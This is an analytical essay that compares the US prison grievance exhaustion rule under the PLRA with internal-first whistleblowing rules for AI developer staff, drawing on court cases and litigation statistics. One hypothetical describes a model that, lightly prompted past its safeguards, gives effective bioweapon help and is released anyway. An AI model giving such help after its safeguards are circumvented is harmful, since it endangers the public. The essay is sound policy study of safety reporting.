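# Prison grievance exhaustion as a model for AI developer employees who report safety concerns

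## What it means to require internal complaints first

Exhaustion is the legal requirement that a person finish one complaint procedure before using another, usually a court. Since 1996, the Prison Litigation Reform Act (PLRA) has imposed a strict version on prisoners in the United States, who must complete the prison's own grievance procedure before suing over prison conditions in federal court. Some employment laws and company policies similarly require whistleblowers, the employees who report wrongdoing or danger at work, to report inside the organisation before reporting outside it. Any such requirement is an internal-first rule. The question is whether such a rule would suit the staff of AI developers, who would have to use company safety channels before going to a regulator or the press.

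Two cases, one real and one hypothetical, show what is at stake in requiring internal complaints first. John McCarthy, the plaintiff in the U.S. Supreme Court case *McCarthy v. Madigan* (1992), was a prisoner at the federal penitentiary in Leavenworth who sued four prison employees, alleging that they had ignored his medical needs after a back operation. The lower courts dismissed his case because he had not completed the prison's grievance procedure. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an essay on gaps in current law, describes a hypothetical employee whose tests show that a model, with a little prompting to get around its safeguards, gives very effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and the employee wants to tell the government.

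In October 2026, three safety researchers alleged that OpenAI had fired them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denied this and cited a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

### Exhaustion, and whose procedure it is

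The exhaustion doctrine comes from administrative law, which governs government agencies. In *McCarthy*, the U.S. Supreme Court gave it two purposes. The first is to protect the authority of the agency Congress put in charge of a programme, and the agency should have a chance to correct its own mistakes before a court steps in. The second is to save effort, because a corrected mistake may end the dispute, and if it doesn't, the agency's proceedings may leave the court a useful record.

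The Court weighed these purposes against the individual's interest in reaching a court promptly. That interest tends to prevail when the procedure would harm the later lawsuit (for instance, through indefinite delay), when the agency may lack the power to grant effective relief, or when the decision-maker is biased or has already decided the matter. McCarthy won mainly because the procedure set short, successive deadlines and could not provide money damages. But courts may weigh these interests only where Congress has not explicitly required exhaustion, and Congress required it for prisoners four years later.

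Only part of this reasoning applies to a company. Congress has not delegated a public programme to any AI developer, so there is no public authority for a court or regulator to defer to. But internal complaints still give a company the chance to correct its own mistakes, and they create a record, which is useful provided someone outside the company can later obtain it.

The effect of requiring internal complaints first depends heavily on who runs the procedure. A person who disputes a Social Security disability decision can argue the case before an administrative law judge who is independent of the staff who made the decision. In most such proceedings the claimant may bring a lawyer, present evidence and cross-examine witnesses. The Legal Aid Society (2016), which represents prisoners in New York, contrasted this with prison practice in a brief to the Supreme Court. In a prison, the adverse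 party and the judge are both prison officials, and appeals generally go to higher officials in the same system. The Society argued that these officials have a reason to dismiss grievances on procedural grounds, since dismissal shields them and their colleagues from liability. The Society was arguing as an advocate, but the structure it described is not in doubt. *More Stories of Jurisdiction-Stripping and Executive Power* (Shay and Kalb, 2007) likewise describes a grievance system "created and administered by the civil rights defendants".

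The two kinds of procedure differ only in degree. The Social Security Administration also reviews its own decisions, and the Department of Justice's *Exhaustion of Administrative Remedies* lists many suits against the government, from tort claims to personnel disputes, in which the plaintiff must go through an agency first. The procedures vary in how independent the decision-maker is of the people accused and in what safeguards the complainant has. On both counts, a company's internal channel (a manager, a hotline or a board committee) is closer to the prison grievance process than to the Social Security hearing. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide to drafting such laws, recommends that the channel be independent of executives and the legal team, preferably under the board. That would make the channel more independent, although the board is still part of the company.

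Labour unions offer an intermediate case. Under the U.S. Code's *Bill of rights; constitution and bylaws of labor organizations*, a member may have to exhaust the union's "reasonable hearing procedures" before suing it, for four months at most. The U.S. Supreme Court's *NLRB v. Marine Workers* (1968) concerned a shipbuilding union whose constitution required members to exhaust all internal remedies before going to any outside tribunal. The union expelled Edwin Holder for going to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal labour agency, without finishing his internal appeals. The Court sided with Holder. It read the four-month provision as allowing courts and agencies to wait while a member tries the union's procedure, but not as allowing unions to punish members who don't. The Court held that a union may not expel a member for taking a complaint straight to the agency if the complaint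 goes beyond the union's internal affairs and touches matters of public law.

An AI safety concern with consequences for the public looks much like Holder's complaint. Justice Harlan agreed with the result but saw a problem with the Court's distinction between internal and public matters, because a member has to risk his membership on his own reading of labour law. An AI employee would face the same problem under a rule that let employees skip the internal step only for "serious" risks.

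### Four ways a rule can bind

Internal-first rules differ in what a person loses by going outside too early.

| How the rule binds | Cost of going outside first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of suing | The court dismisses the claim | The PLRA's bar on federal suits by prisoners |
| Condition of protection from retaliation | The law no longer shields the employee from punishment | New York's labour law, which generally protects a report to a public body only after a good-faith effort to notify the employer |
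| Duty in a contract or company policy | Discipline, expulsion or a suit for breach | The constitution of Holder's union |
| Voluntary norm | No formal penalty | An engineer who takes a worry to a manager before telling anyone else |

The prison rule is severe because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Woodford v. Ngo* (2006) that it requires proper exhaustion, which means meeting every deadline and formal requirement of the grievance procedure. A prisoner who files late can lose the claim permanently. A rule that makes internal complaints a condition of protection still leaves an employee free to call a regulator, but most people can risk the call only if it is a protected disclosure, a report for which the law forbids the employer to punish them.

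Contracts can be stricter than an exhaustion requirement. A blanket nondisclosure agreement bars employees from taking a concern outside the company even after they have completed its internal complaints process. LawAI points out that US law by default lets companies hold employees to broad nondisclosure agreements, and that even an agreement a court might refuse to enforce can deter people. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between signing such terms, along with a promise not to criticise the company, and giving up equity they had already earned. The company apologised and promised to drop the terms from future contracts.

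Many employees already follow the voluntary norm of complaining internally first. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that three-quarters of people who received awards for tips about securities violations had first tried to raise the matter internally. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *New AIWI Resource*, a set of case studies, reports that named whistleblowers in six cases did the same. Both samples include only people who eventually went outside, so they omit everyone who complained internally and stopped there, whether satisfied or frightened, and everyone who never complained.

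Even so, these figures are relevant to what a mandatory rule could add. In *Woodford* the U.S. Supreme Court observed that an exhaustion requirement is "obviously unnecessary" for people who would exhaust anyway. It changes behaviour only among those who would not. The Court's majority had in mind people who think the procedure would be a waste of time in their own case, or who act in bad faith. Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought that prisoners had little reason to avoid the grievance system unless they feared retaliation. Much of the disagreement over internal-first rules depends on which of these descriptions fits the minority who skip the internal step. If they are mostly impatient or malicious, a rule that disciplines them does little harm, but if they are mostly afraid, or have good reason to think the managers they would report to are the problem, the rule places the greatest burden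 on the people whose information matters most.

### Three audiences, and the quarrel over their order

*Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* names three kinds of recipient for a disclosure: the employer, a government body, and the public, often through the press. A report to a regulator, law enforcement body or legislator is an external report, and giving information to the press or the public is public disclosure.

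The argument for telling the employer first is practical. Managers can halt a release the same afternoon, which few regulators could do, and colleagues who know the system can correct a mistaken worry. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* suggests that good internal channels could help deal with problems early and make people less likely to take their fears and documents elsewhere. Employers also worry that government rewards discourage employees from reporting internally first. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's note, discusses a Justice Department programme that credits whistleblowers only for misconduct the department does not already know about. Employees therefore have a reason to go to the department before telling the company, and the company has a reason to report quickly too.

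Advocates of direct access to regulators base their case on what employees know. Ganz and Koch argue that employees can detect risks far better than any regulator could, because AI changes so quickly and is developed inside such closed companies. If employees must complain internally first, the company decides how quickly and fully to respond, and it may learn who is complaining. But Ganz and Koch acknowledge that a report to an agency achieves little unless the agency has the power to act and the technical expertise to understand the report.

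Whether the law should protect disclosures to the press is a separate dispute. LawAI warns that protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its staff, and that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. Federal trade secret law already distinguishes confidential reports from public disclosure. Since 2016 it has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Ganz and Koch note that international best practice protects public disclosure when the danger is urgent or grave, or when wrongdoing goes persistently unaddressed, but they advise against writing this into US law because they see no American precedent for it. A law could therefore put the press last, as Ganz and Koch in effect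 do, without requiring employees to tell the company before the authorities.

### Delay, inequity and suppression

Three tests apply to every regime in the sections that follow.

Delay is the time until someone able to act knows of the problem, rather than the time until the complaint is resolved. If the employee's manager can fix the fault and is willing to, an internal report involves almost no delay. If only a regulator would act, every day spent in the internal procedure adds to the delay. The evidence consists of written deadlines, actual response times, unanswered complaints, and the gap between the first internal report and the first external one. In the federal prison procedure that McCarthy faced, the time limits for the prisoner's filings and the officials' answers added up to 140 days. The union provision sets a limit of four months. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive, as Ganz and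 Koch summarise it, requires acknowledgement of a report within seven days and substantive feedback within three months. As the Court recognised in *McCarthy*, even a reasonable timetable can be too slow if the harm will be irreparable before the time runs out.

Inequity concerns whose claims fail for reasons other than merit. Stevens complained in *Woodford* that the rule of proper exhaustion "bars litigation at random", whether a claim is meritorious or frivolous. The Legal Aid Society collected examples. In one, a court dismissed a prisoner's claim of inadequate medical care because he had sent in a carbon copy of the form and his original then arrived too late. In another, officials returned a grievance unprocessed because the prisoner had written it in pink ink. Such failures are unrelated to merit, but they probably affect people with little schooling and no lawyer more often. Evidence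 of inequity includes the share of complaints that fail on procedure and any pattern in who files those complaints.

AI staff are better educated and much better paid than most prisoners, but their circumstances differ. An employee whose visa depends on the job may lose both the salary and the right to stay in the country. Contractors and unpaid testers may fall outside the law's protection. Employees may also have equity at stake. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at the AI developer Anthropic, roughly half of it in equity.

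Suppression happens when people never make well-founded claims, or when nobody with power hears them. It is the hardest of the three to measure, because a complaint that nobody made leaves no record. A fall in complaints could mean that a rule has weeded out weak ones or suppressed strong ones. Better evidence comes from cases where an independent body later confirmed the complaint. Shay and Kalb describe a boy in an Indiana juvenile facility who was repeatedly beaten and sexually assaulted. His mother reported his injuries to officials all the way up to the governor. A court dismissed the family's federal claims because the boy had not filed a grievance within two business days. About two months later, the Justice Department found that the facility was failing to protect the children in its care.

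Surveys of why people stay silent and records of retaliation are also relevant. In Ganz and Koch's view, the main deterrent to whistleblowing is the belief that nothing will happen, and an internal channel that responds slowly or not at all reinforces that belief. The U.S. Supreme Court made a related point in *Marine Workers*, saying that the public issue never gets a hearing "[i]f the member becomes exhausted, instead of the remedies". In *Ross v. Blake* (2016), the Court later described how a procedure can exist on paper and still be useless: officials may never grant relief, the rules may be too opaque for an ordinary person to follow, or staff may block complainants by misleading or intimidating them. An investigator could look for each of these problems in a company as easily as in a prison.

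### How far the comparison goes

The analogy between prisons and AI companies is loose in places. A prisoner usually seeks a remedy for his own injury, while a safety researcher usually warns of harm to other people, who cannot complain because they do not know of it. Unlike the prisoner, the researcher can resign. The prisoner wants to reach a court, which can order a remedy, while the researcher may be turning to an agency or a journalist without that power. But both face a procedure run by the organisation they are complaining about, and a possible penalty for going around it.

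Proposed reporting rules for AI staff range from mild to strict. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the *Right to Warn* letter, which asked companies for an anonymous route to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) describes the whistleblower protections that California and the EU already have in their rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. LawAI raises the possibility of legally protecting only reports made to a single government office, which would exclude reports to the press. Copying the prison rule in full would be stricter than any of these, because an employee who missed a company deadline would lose protection for good.

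## How the prison exhaustion rule works

Section 1997e(a) of title 42 of the U.S. Code, *Suits by prisoners* (2023), bars prisoners from suing under federal law over prison conditions "until such administrative remedies as are available are exhausted". These remedies are whatever grievance procedure the prison runs. The rule applies to people in jails, prisons and other correctional facilities, including those awaiting trial.

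Most of the suits that the exhaustion rule affects are brought under section 1983, a civil rights law that lets people sue state and local officials for violating their federal rights. Other people who sue under this law can ordinarily go straight to court. A driver whom the police beat at a traffic stop can sue without first complaining to the police department, but a prisoner whom a guard beats has to complain to the prison before suing.

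### The pause that came before

Until 1980, prisoners with constitutional claims could go straight to court. That year, the U.S. *Civil Rights of Institutionalized Persons Act* allowed judges to pause a state prisoner's section 1983 suit while the prisoner tried the grievance system. A judge could do this only if the system met federal minimum standards and offered "plain, speedy, and effective" remedies, and if a pause seemed "appropriate and in the interests of justice" in that case. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, the pause could last at most 90 days until September 1994, when Congress raised the limit to 180. Skipping the grievance procedure could therefore delay a prisoner's suit by some months, but the suit could still go ahead.

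The 1980 law gave judges discretion to pause a prisoner's suit while the prisoner used the grievance system, but the PLRA bars the suit until the prisoner has exhausted that system. The PLRA also dropped the federal standards and extended the requirement to federal prisoners and to claims under any federal law. These changes affected prisoners' incentives, and they also weakened states' incentive to run good grievance systems. Under the 1980 law, a state had to meet the standards if it wanted judges to send prisoners back to its grievance system. Since 1996, a state has benefited from the rule even if its procedure is mediocre, as long as prisoners can use it. The Attorney General also cannot sue a state merely for having no grievance procedure or for ignoring the one it has.

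### Three levels and up to 230 days

Procedures differ from state to state, but the federal one is a fair example of a staged system. The *Administrative Remedy Program*, in the government's online regulations (the eCFR), sets out the steps. A prisoner first raises the problem informally with staff. If that fails, the prisoner files a written request with the warden, then appeals to a regional director, and finally to the General Counsel of the Bureau of Prisons. All three are officials of the prison system. The time limits below are in calendar days.

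| Who decides | Prisoner's time to file | Official's time to reply | Possible extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warden | 20 days from the event, including the informal attempt | 20 days | 20 days |
| Regional director | 20 days from the warden's signature | 30 days | 30 days |
| General Counsel | 30 days from the regional director's signature | 40 days | 20 days |
| Total | 70 days | 90 days | 70 days |

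A prisoner who files every paper immediately may still wait 90 days if officials use their ordinary time. If the prisoner instead uses all the time allowed for filing, the total is 160 days, which is 20 more than in the version McCarthy faced. If officials also extend all three of their deadlines, the total reaches 230 days, or about seven and a half months. The process can be shorter if officials answer early. It can also run past 230 days, because the time for a reply starts only when staff log the filing, and a form that staff send back for correction adds more.

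Two provisions limit the harm from slow replies. If no reply arrives in time, the prisoner may treat the silence as a denial and move to the next level. When a request concerns an emergency that threatens the prisoner's immediate health or welfare, the warden must answer by the third day. But the regulation sets no faster timetable for emergency appeals, so if the warden refuses the request, the two remaining levels can take another 70 days even if the prisoner appeals immediately.

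Requests and appeals must meet many formal requirements. A request may contain only one complaint, or a reasonable number of closely related ones, and may use no more than one extra page. An appeal must include copies of everything filed at lower levels and may not raise anything new. A lawyer or relative may help but may not file for the prisoner, and waiting for their help does not excuse lateness unless staff caused the delay. Wardens must arrange help for prisoners who cannot read or who have a disability, and officials may extend a deadline for a good reason, such as illness or a long transfer between prisons. *A Snapshot of The BOP's Administrative Remedy Program* (Wong, 2015), a summary by one of the Bureau's lawyers, describes a "20 day time limit, but policy preaches flexibility". Many officials may well be flexible, but a prisoner cannot count on it.

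The regulation also lets some prisoners bypass the warden. A prisoner who reasonably believes that a complaint would be dangerous if it became known in the prison may mark it "Sensitive" and send it straight to the regional director, with a written explanation. If the regional office disagrees that the complaint is sensitive, the prisoner can file with the warden or appeal the refusal to the General Counsel, the next level. The bypass therefore helps only if an official elsewhere in the same organisation accepts that the fear is justified.

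### What a prisoner has to finish

The statute doesn't define "available" or "exhausted", so the U.S. Supreme Court has settled the meaning of both words in a series of cases.

Timothy Booth, a prisoner in Pennsylvania, alleged that officers had bruised his wrists by twisting his handcuffs, thrown cleaning material in his face and denied him medical care. He filed a grievance and lost, but did not appeal within the prison system. By the time his case reached the U.S. Supreme Court, he wanted only money, which Pennsylvania's grievance procedure could not award. *Booth v. Churner* (2001) held unanimously that he still had to finish the procedure, because the officials running it could take some action on his complaint. The Court reasoned that prisoners must exhaust the process regardless of the form of relief it offers. It also noted that Congress had deleted the word "effective" from the 1980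 law after the Court relied on it in *McCarthy*.

*Porter v. Nussle* (2002) tested whether the rule covered violence by guards. Ronald Nussle alleged that officers at a Connecticut prison ordered him out of his cell, struck him, kneed him in the back and told him they would kill him if he reported it. The prison's rules gave him 30 days to file a grievance. He filed none, and sued almost three years later. An appeals court let the suit go ahead because it read "prison conditions" to mean circumstances that affect everyone in a prison. It also noted that the law's supporters in Congress had talked about trivial suits, such as one over being served the wrong kind of peanut butter.

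The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, again unanimously, and held that the rule covers every suit about prison life. It saw no sense in letting a prisoner go straight to court over a single beating but not over routine beatings. It also thought that prison authorities had as much interest in hearing promptly about brutality as about any other staff wrongdoing. The authorities do have that interest, but the men who had allegedly threatened Nussle worked for them. The Court did not address such threats until *Ross*, fourteen years later.

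The U.S. Supreme Court's *Woodford v. Ngo* (2006) decided what happens to a prisoner who uses the procedure but makes a mistake, which neither of those cases did. Viet Mike Ngo, serving a life sentence in California, spent two months in segregation for alleged "inappropriate activity" in the prison chapel. He said that after his release from segregation, officials barred him from special programmes, including religious activities. He filed a grievance about six months after the restriction began, and the prison rejected it because the deadline was 15 working days. Ngo filed again, arguing that his complaint could not be late because the restriction was still in force, and the prison rejected that too.

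Ngo argued that he had met the statute's requirement to exhaust available remedies because none were available any longer. The Court answered that the statute uses "exhausted" as administrative law does, to mean proper exhaustion, so a late grievance doesn't count.

### The case for strictness, and the dissent

Justice Alito, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Woodford*, relied on the benefits the Court had named in *McCarthy*: the prison can correct its own errors, and the court gets a useful record. He added that fewer prisoners sue, because some win their grievances and others lose interest after hearing the prison's response. The remaining suits are also better, because an early grievance lets investigators question witnesses while memories are fresh.

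Alito argued that none of this would happen unless prisoners were penalized for breaking the rules. A prisoner who wanted to avoid the grievance system could file late on purpose, wait for the rejection and go to court. He compared exhaustion without a penalty to a copy of an aeroplane that lacks a wing. He answered the objection that prisoners are often poorly educated and have no lawyer by saying that grievance forms are fairly simple, and that prisoners who sue usually represent themselves under strict court deadlines anyway. He dismissed as speculative the worry that prisons would write rules to trap people because, in his view, officials who want order have a reason to run a system that prisoners see as meaningful.

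Justice Stevens, dissenting with two other justices, thought the statute did not impose this penalty. The word "until" concerns timing, and Congress had said nothing about losing a claim permanently over a procedural error. He also doubted that the penalty was needed. Prison officials hear about the problem even when a grievance is late, and in most states they can choose to consider it. Prisoners gain little by avoiding the procedure, since the court will decide the case afresh whatever the prison concluded. Prisoner suits had also fallen sharply before any appeals court read the PLRA to require proper exhaustion. Alito attributed the fall to other parts of the Act, such as the early screening of complaints by judges.

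Stevens was most concerned about who would lose under the rule, which he suspected would do more harm to good claims than to bad ones. People who file frivolous complaints tend to file many and so learn the procedure, while someone with one serious complaint has probably never used it. Grievance deadlines were generally no more than 15 days, and in nine states they were between two and five. Stevens described a prisoner who complained that an official had encouraged him to kill himself. The prison dismissed the grievance because it read his complaint as two claims, one about the official's remarks and one about health care, and its rules allowed only one per form. Another prisoner had explained a delay in copying his documents in a letter to the head of the corrections department, when the rules said he should write to the official in charge of grievance appeals.

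Alito's argument is a good reason to penalise people who deliberately avoid the procedure, but a much weaker reason to penalise those who miss a deadline by accident or out of fear. The strict rule brought few of the promised benefits in Ngo's case, because the prison rejected his grievance as late without deciding whether the restriction was justified. Stevens proposed that courts dismiss only the suits of prisoners who had deliberately bypassed the system. The majority objected that this rule had no basis in the PLRA or in existing exhaustion law. That is a reason for courts not to read the rule into the statute, but a legislature could still enact it.

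Justice Breyer agreed that the PLRA requires proper exhaustion, but he thought it also carried over the traditional exceptions of administrative law, such as futility and hardship. Ten years later the Court refused to add such exceptions.

### Who has to raise the point

Some lower courts had made the rule even stricter. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Decision in Jones v. Bock*, they had adopted their own procedural rules to enforce exhaustion and help judges screen cases early. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected these rules in *Jones v. Bock* (2007), a case brought by Michigan prisoners. Failure to exhaust is an affirmative defence, so the defendant has to raise it, and the prisoner does not have to show in the complaint that he finished the grievance procedure.

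Whether a defendant raises exhaustion can decide a case. Shaidon Blake, a prisoner in Maryland, sued two guards over a single assault without first filing a grievance. James Madigan did not raise exhaustion, and a jury awarded Blake $50,000 against him. Michael Ross did raise it, and the trial judge dismissed the claim against him.

### When a procedure is not available

Blake's suit against Ross became the leading case on the availability exception, the rule that a prisoner must exhaust only the procedures that can be used in practice. Blake said that two guards, Madigan and Ross, were moving him to a segregation unit when Madigan punched him four times in the face, driving his head into a wall, while Ross held him. Blake reported the assault to a senior officer the same day. The prison system's Internal Investigative Unit investigated for a year and condemned Madigan, who resigned to avoid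 being fired, but it made no findings about Ross. Blake never filed the standard grievance with the warden because he thought the investigation replaced it.

An appeals court excused Blake because it considered his mistake reasonable. In *Ross v. Blake* (2016), Justice Kagan rejected that approach, writing that courts may make exceptions to exhaustion rules they invented themselves but not to one that Congress made mandatory. The vote was 8–0 (SCOTUSblog, *Ross v. Blake*), although Breyer joined only part of the opinion. Blake had told the prison promptly, and the prison had investigated and largely confirmed his account, but he was still required to use the designated procedure if it was available to him.

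Kagan then described the three ways a grievance procedure can be unavailable. It can be a dead end, because the officials in charge have no power to grant any relief or consistently refuse to grant it. Its rules can be too opaque to follow, though ordinary ambiguity is not enough, and a prisoner who faces two reasonable readings is supposed to "err on the side of exhaustion". Officials can also obstruct its use through "machination, misrepresentation, or intimidation".

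Blake had a plausible argument under the exception. Maryland instructed prisoners in its handbook to use the ordinary grievance process for complaints about force, yet wardens routinely dismissed such grievances when the investigative unit had an open case. Some wardens had a rubber stamp for these dismissals. The state's lawyers could not find a case in which a warden had considered the merits while an investigation was under way. But a few prisoners had ignored the warden's dismissal, appealed, and received a decision on the merits. Kagan found these cases perplexing and sent the matter back to the lower court.

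The exception is narrower than the old requirement of a "plain, speedy, and effective" remedy. A slow procedure can be available, and so can a confusing one if an ordinary prisoner could eventually make sense of it. Kagan expected unavailability to be uncommon, because prisons have their own reasons for keeping grievance systems working. Alito had made much the same assumption in *Woodford*.

A prisoner who alleges obstruction also has to prove what officials did, often with little or no paperwork. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Perttu v. Richards* (2025), Kyle Richards alleged that Thomas Perttu, an employee at his Michigan prison, had sexually abused him and other prisoners. He said that when he tried to file grievances, Perttu tore up the forms and threatened to kill him if he filed more. Perttu replied that Richards had not exhausted the grievance procedure, and a prison grievance coordinator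 swore that there was no record of any such grievances. There would be no record whether Richards had never filed or Perttu had destroyed the forms.

A magistrate judge heard the evidence by video. Richards, who had no lawyer at that stage, questioned witnesses who said they had seen Perttu destroy the forms. Perttu denied it. The magistrate judge did not find the witnesses credible, and the trial court dismissed the case for failure to exhaust. Richards had also claimed that destroying the forms violated his First Amendment right to file grievances, so the judge's finding on exhaustion in effect decided that claim too, without a jury.

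The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a jury must decide exhaustion when the question overlaps with the merits of a claim that would go to a jury. The PLRA does not specify who decides, and the majority took that silence to mean that the usual practice of the federal courts applies. Justice Barrett, dissenting, thought that silence could not create a right to a jury, and that the constitutional right did not depend on how far the facts overlapped. The decision does not help a prisoner whose exhaustion dispute is separate from the merits, such as one who missed a deadline because he misread the rules.

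*Perttu* also showed that a dismissal is usually final. The trial court had dismissed Richards's case "without prejudice", which in theory left him free to complete the grievance procedure and sue again. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that doing so is "impossible in most cases", because grievance deadlines are measured in days and will have passed long before a court rules. Some prison systems let officials excuse lateness, but Perttu's lawyers had no evidence of how often they did.

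### Lawsuits only

The rule applies only to bringing a federal lawsuit about prison conditions. Its text does not cover claims under state law. In *Porter*, the U.S. Supreme Court suggested that the rule also excludes claims that arose before the person went to prison, such as a suit against the arresting officer. The rule does not require a prisoner to file a grievance before writing to a newspaper, a member of Congress or the Justice Department.

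Congress provided for reports to the Justice Department in the same part of the U.S. Code. The Attorney General must explain to Congress each year how the department receives and evaluates complaints about conditions in institutions. Another section forbids retaliation against anyone who reports conditions that may violate the law, and it does not require the person to have complained internally first. The department can sue a state over "egregious or flagrant" conditions that cause grievous harm as part of a pattern or practice. In the Indiana juvenile case, the department reached its finding even though the boy had not filed a grievance in time.

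An internal-first rule that held back reports to regulators, or protected them only if the employee had first used a company procedure, would therefore go further than the PLRA does. A prisoner's freedom to write to the authorities is still a limited substitute for a lawsuit. The Attorney General chooses which cases to bring, looks for patterns rather than single incidents, and asks the court to change conditions in the institution. A prisoner who wants compensation for his own injury has to sue for it himself, and he must exhaust the grievance procedure before bringing a federal claim.

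## What the prison record shows on delay, inequity and suppression

The PLRA has governed prisoners' lawsuits for thirty years, long enough to compare its effects with its supporters' promises. Senator Orrin Hatch, a supporter, said in 1995 that the law would keep inmates from abusing the federal courts without stopping them from raising legitimate claims. Court statistics show how many suits prisoners file and how many succeed, but they omit claims that never reached a court. Evidence about those claims comes from grievance records, a survey of prison policies and individual cases.

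### Fewer lawsuits

Prisoners brought about 40,000 suits in 1995, nearly a fifth of the federal civil docket (Schlanger, *Inmate Litigation*, 2003). Margo Schlanger, a law professor at the University of Michigan, has updated the count several times since. She criticizes the Act and represented prisoners' rights groups in *Woodford*, but her figures come from official data and she publishes the code behind them.

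Schlanger (2021), in *Prison and Jail Civil Rights/Conditions Cases*, reports 39,053 suits in the 1995 fiscal year and 26,095 in 1997, the first full year under the Act. The rate fell faster, from 24.5 suits per 1,000 prisoners to 15.0, because the prison population was growing. It reached a low of 9.6 in 2007 and rose to 12.1 by 2018. Her latest update, Schlanger (2022), published under the same title, extends the series to 2021. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Prisoner Petitions Filed, by Nature of Suit* covers later years, using slightly different categories. It lists 41,679 suits over prison conditions and civil rights in 1995, 24,614 in 2005 and 30,192 in 2024, so most of the fall has lasted.

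The increase in prisoner lawsuits that worried Congress came mainly from the growth of prisons. Between 1981 and 1995, the number of suits more than doubled while the number of people behind bars nearly tripled. The rate of suits was higher in 1981, at 29.1 per 1,000 prisoners, than in 1995.

### Whether the remaining suits were better

In *Porter*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that Congress wanted to improve the quality of prisoner suits as well as reduce their quantity. A drop in quantity doesn't show that quality improved, because dismissing suits at random would also reduce their number. Schlanger and Shay (2007) proposed a test of quality in *Preserving the Rule of Law in America's Prisons*. If the Act mostly removes weak suits, prisoners should win a larger share of those that remain.

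An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that 100 prisoners with sound claims and 100 with weak ones must complete a three-step grievance procedure. At each step, some drop out or make a mistake that ends their claim.

| Losses at each step | Sound claims left | Weak claims left | Sound share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of sound claims, 20% of weak ones | 51 | 51 | 50% |
| 10% of sound claims, 40% of weak ones | 73 | 22 | 77% |
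| 30% of sound claims, 10% of weak ones | 34 | 73 | 32% |

If the steps stop sound and weak claims at the same rate, the number of claims halves but the share that are sound stays the same. That share rises only if weak claims drop out at a higher rate, as Justice Alito expected in *Woodford*, and falls if people with sound claims find the procedure harder, as Justice Stevens feared. Even the procedure that screens well stops 27 of the 100 sound claims.

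Schlanger's tables show what happened. She counts a case as a success if the prisoner won it, settled it or voluntarily dropped it. She includes dropped cases because plaintiffs may drop a case after settling. The last column below is calculated from her figures.

| Fiscal year | Suits filed per 1,000 prisoners | Success rate | Successful suits per 1,000 prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 24.5 | 13.8% | 3.4 |
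| 1997 | 15.0 | 13.3% | 2.6 |
| 2006 | 10.0 | 9.1% | 0.9 |
| 2014 | 11.3 | 14.7% | 1.6 |
| 2018 | 12.1 | 14.6% | 1.7 |

Schlanger and Shay wrote when the success rate was near its lowest point, and concluded that prisoners with good claims faced "new and often insurmountable obstacles". The rate has since recovered to about where it stood before the Act, ranging from 12.6% to 14.7% from 2013 to 2020. The long-run pattern is closest to the first row of the illustration, where prisoners file far fewer suits of much the same quality.

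A defender of the Act can point out that courts and prison officials deal with many fewer suits, and that those that remain are no worse. Schlanger and Shay themselves called the drop "salutary", because so many prisoner suits are frivolous. The success rate could also stay flat even if the grievance system works. If officials fix the problems behind the strongest complaints, those prisoners have no reason to sue, and the suits that reach court will be weaker on average.

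Prisoners brought about half as many successful suits per person in 2018 as in 1995. A rule that removed only weak claims would not have caused this drop. Prisons may have improved, or may have resolved more complaints internally. Unless one of these changes explains the drop, sound claims disappeared along with weak ones.

### Other causes

The exhaustion rule was only one part of the Act. Prison Policy Initiative's *Slamming the Courthouse Door* (2021) lists others: the Act makes prisoners pay filing fees that poor people outside prison are exempt from, sharply caps what their lawyers can earn, makes settlement harder, and weakens courts' power to order changes in prisons. It also bars damages for mental or emotional injury unless the prisoner can show a physical injury. These provisions all became law in April 1996, and filing statistics don't distinguish prisoners who gave up over the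 fee from those who missed a grievance deadline.

The fall in the share of prisoners with lawyers probably explains part of the change in success rates. The plaintiff had no lawyer in 83% of the prisoner civil rights cases that ended in 1996, 97% in 2004 and 92% in 2020. In other civil rights cases outside employment, the 2020 figure was 29%. Littman (2023) writes in *Managing Pro Se Prisoner Litigation* that prisoners without a lawyer almost always lose, while those who obtain one get serious consideration and are much more likely to succeed. Few lawyers have a financial reason to take these cases. Among the cases from 2012 in which prisoners won damages from a court, the median award was $4,185.

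The timing doesn't clearly implicate the strict form of exhaustion either. Filings had already collapsed, as Stevens noted in *Woodford*, before appeals courts began requiring proper exhaustion in 2002. The success rate was lowest in 2005 and 2006, then rose after *Woodford* made the requirement national. Results also varied widely among states under the same federal law. Between 1995 and 2018, the filing rate fell by 91% in Iowa and 4% in New York, but rose by 77% in Illinois. Local factors such as prison conditions, grievance rules and the supply of lawyers must have mattered a great deal.

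Shay and Kalb surveyed the reported decisions that cited *Woodford* soon after it came out. When courts ruled on exhaustion, they dismissed the entire case more often than not, and every claim survived in fewer than 15% of the decisions. The survey leaves out unreported rulings and cases in which nobody raised exhaustion, so it doesn't measure the share of all prisoner suits that fail on exhaustion.

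These disputes use up some of the effort that exhaustion was meant to save. Schlanger and Ginsberg (2022), in *Pandemic Rules*, searched a legal database for decisions citing the provision and got 10,000 results, the most the database would display.

### Months of waiting

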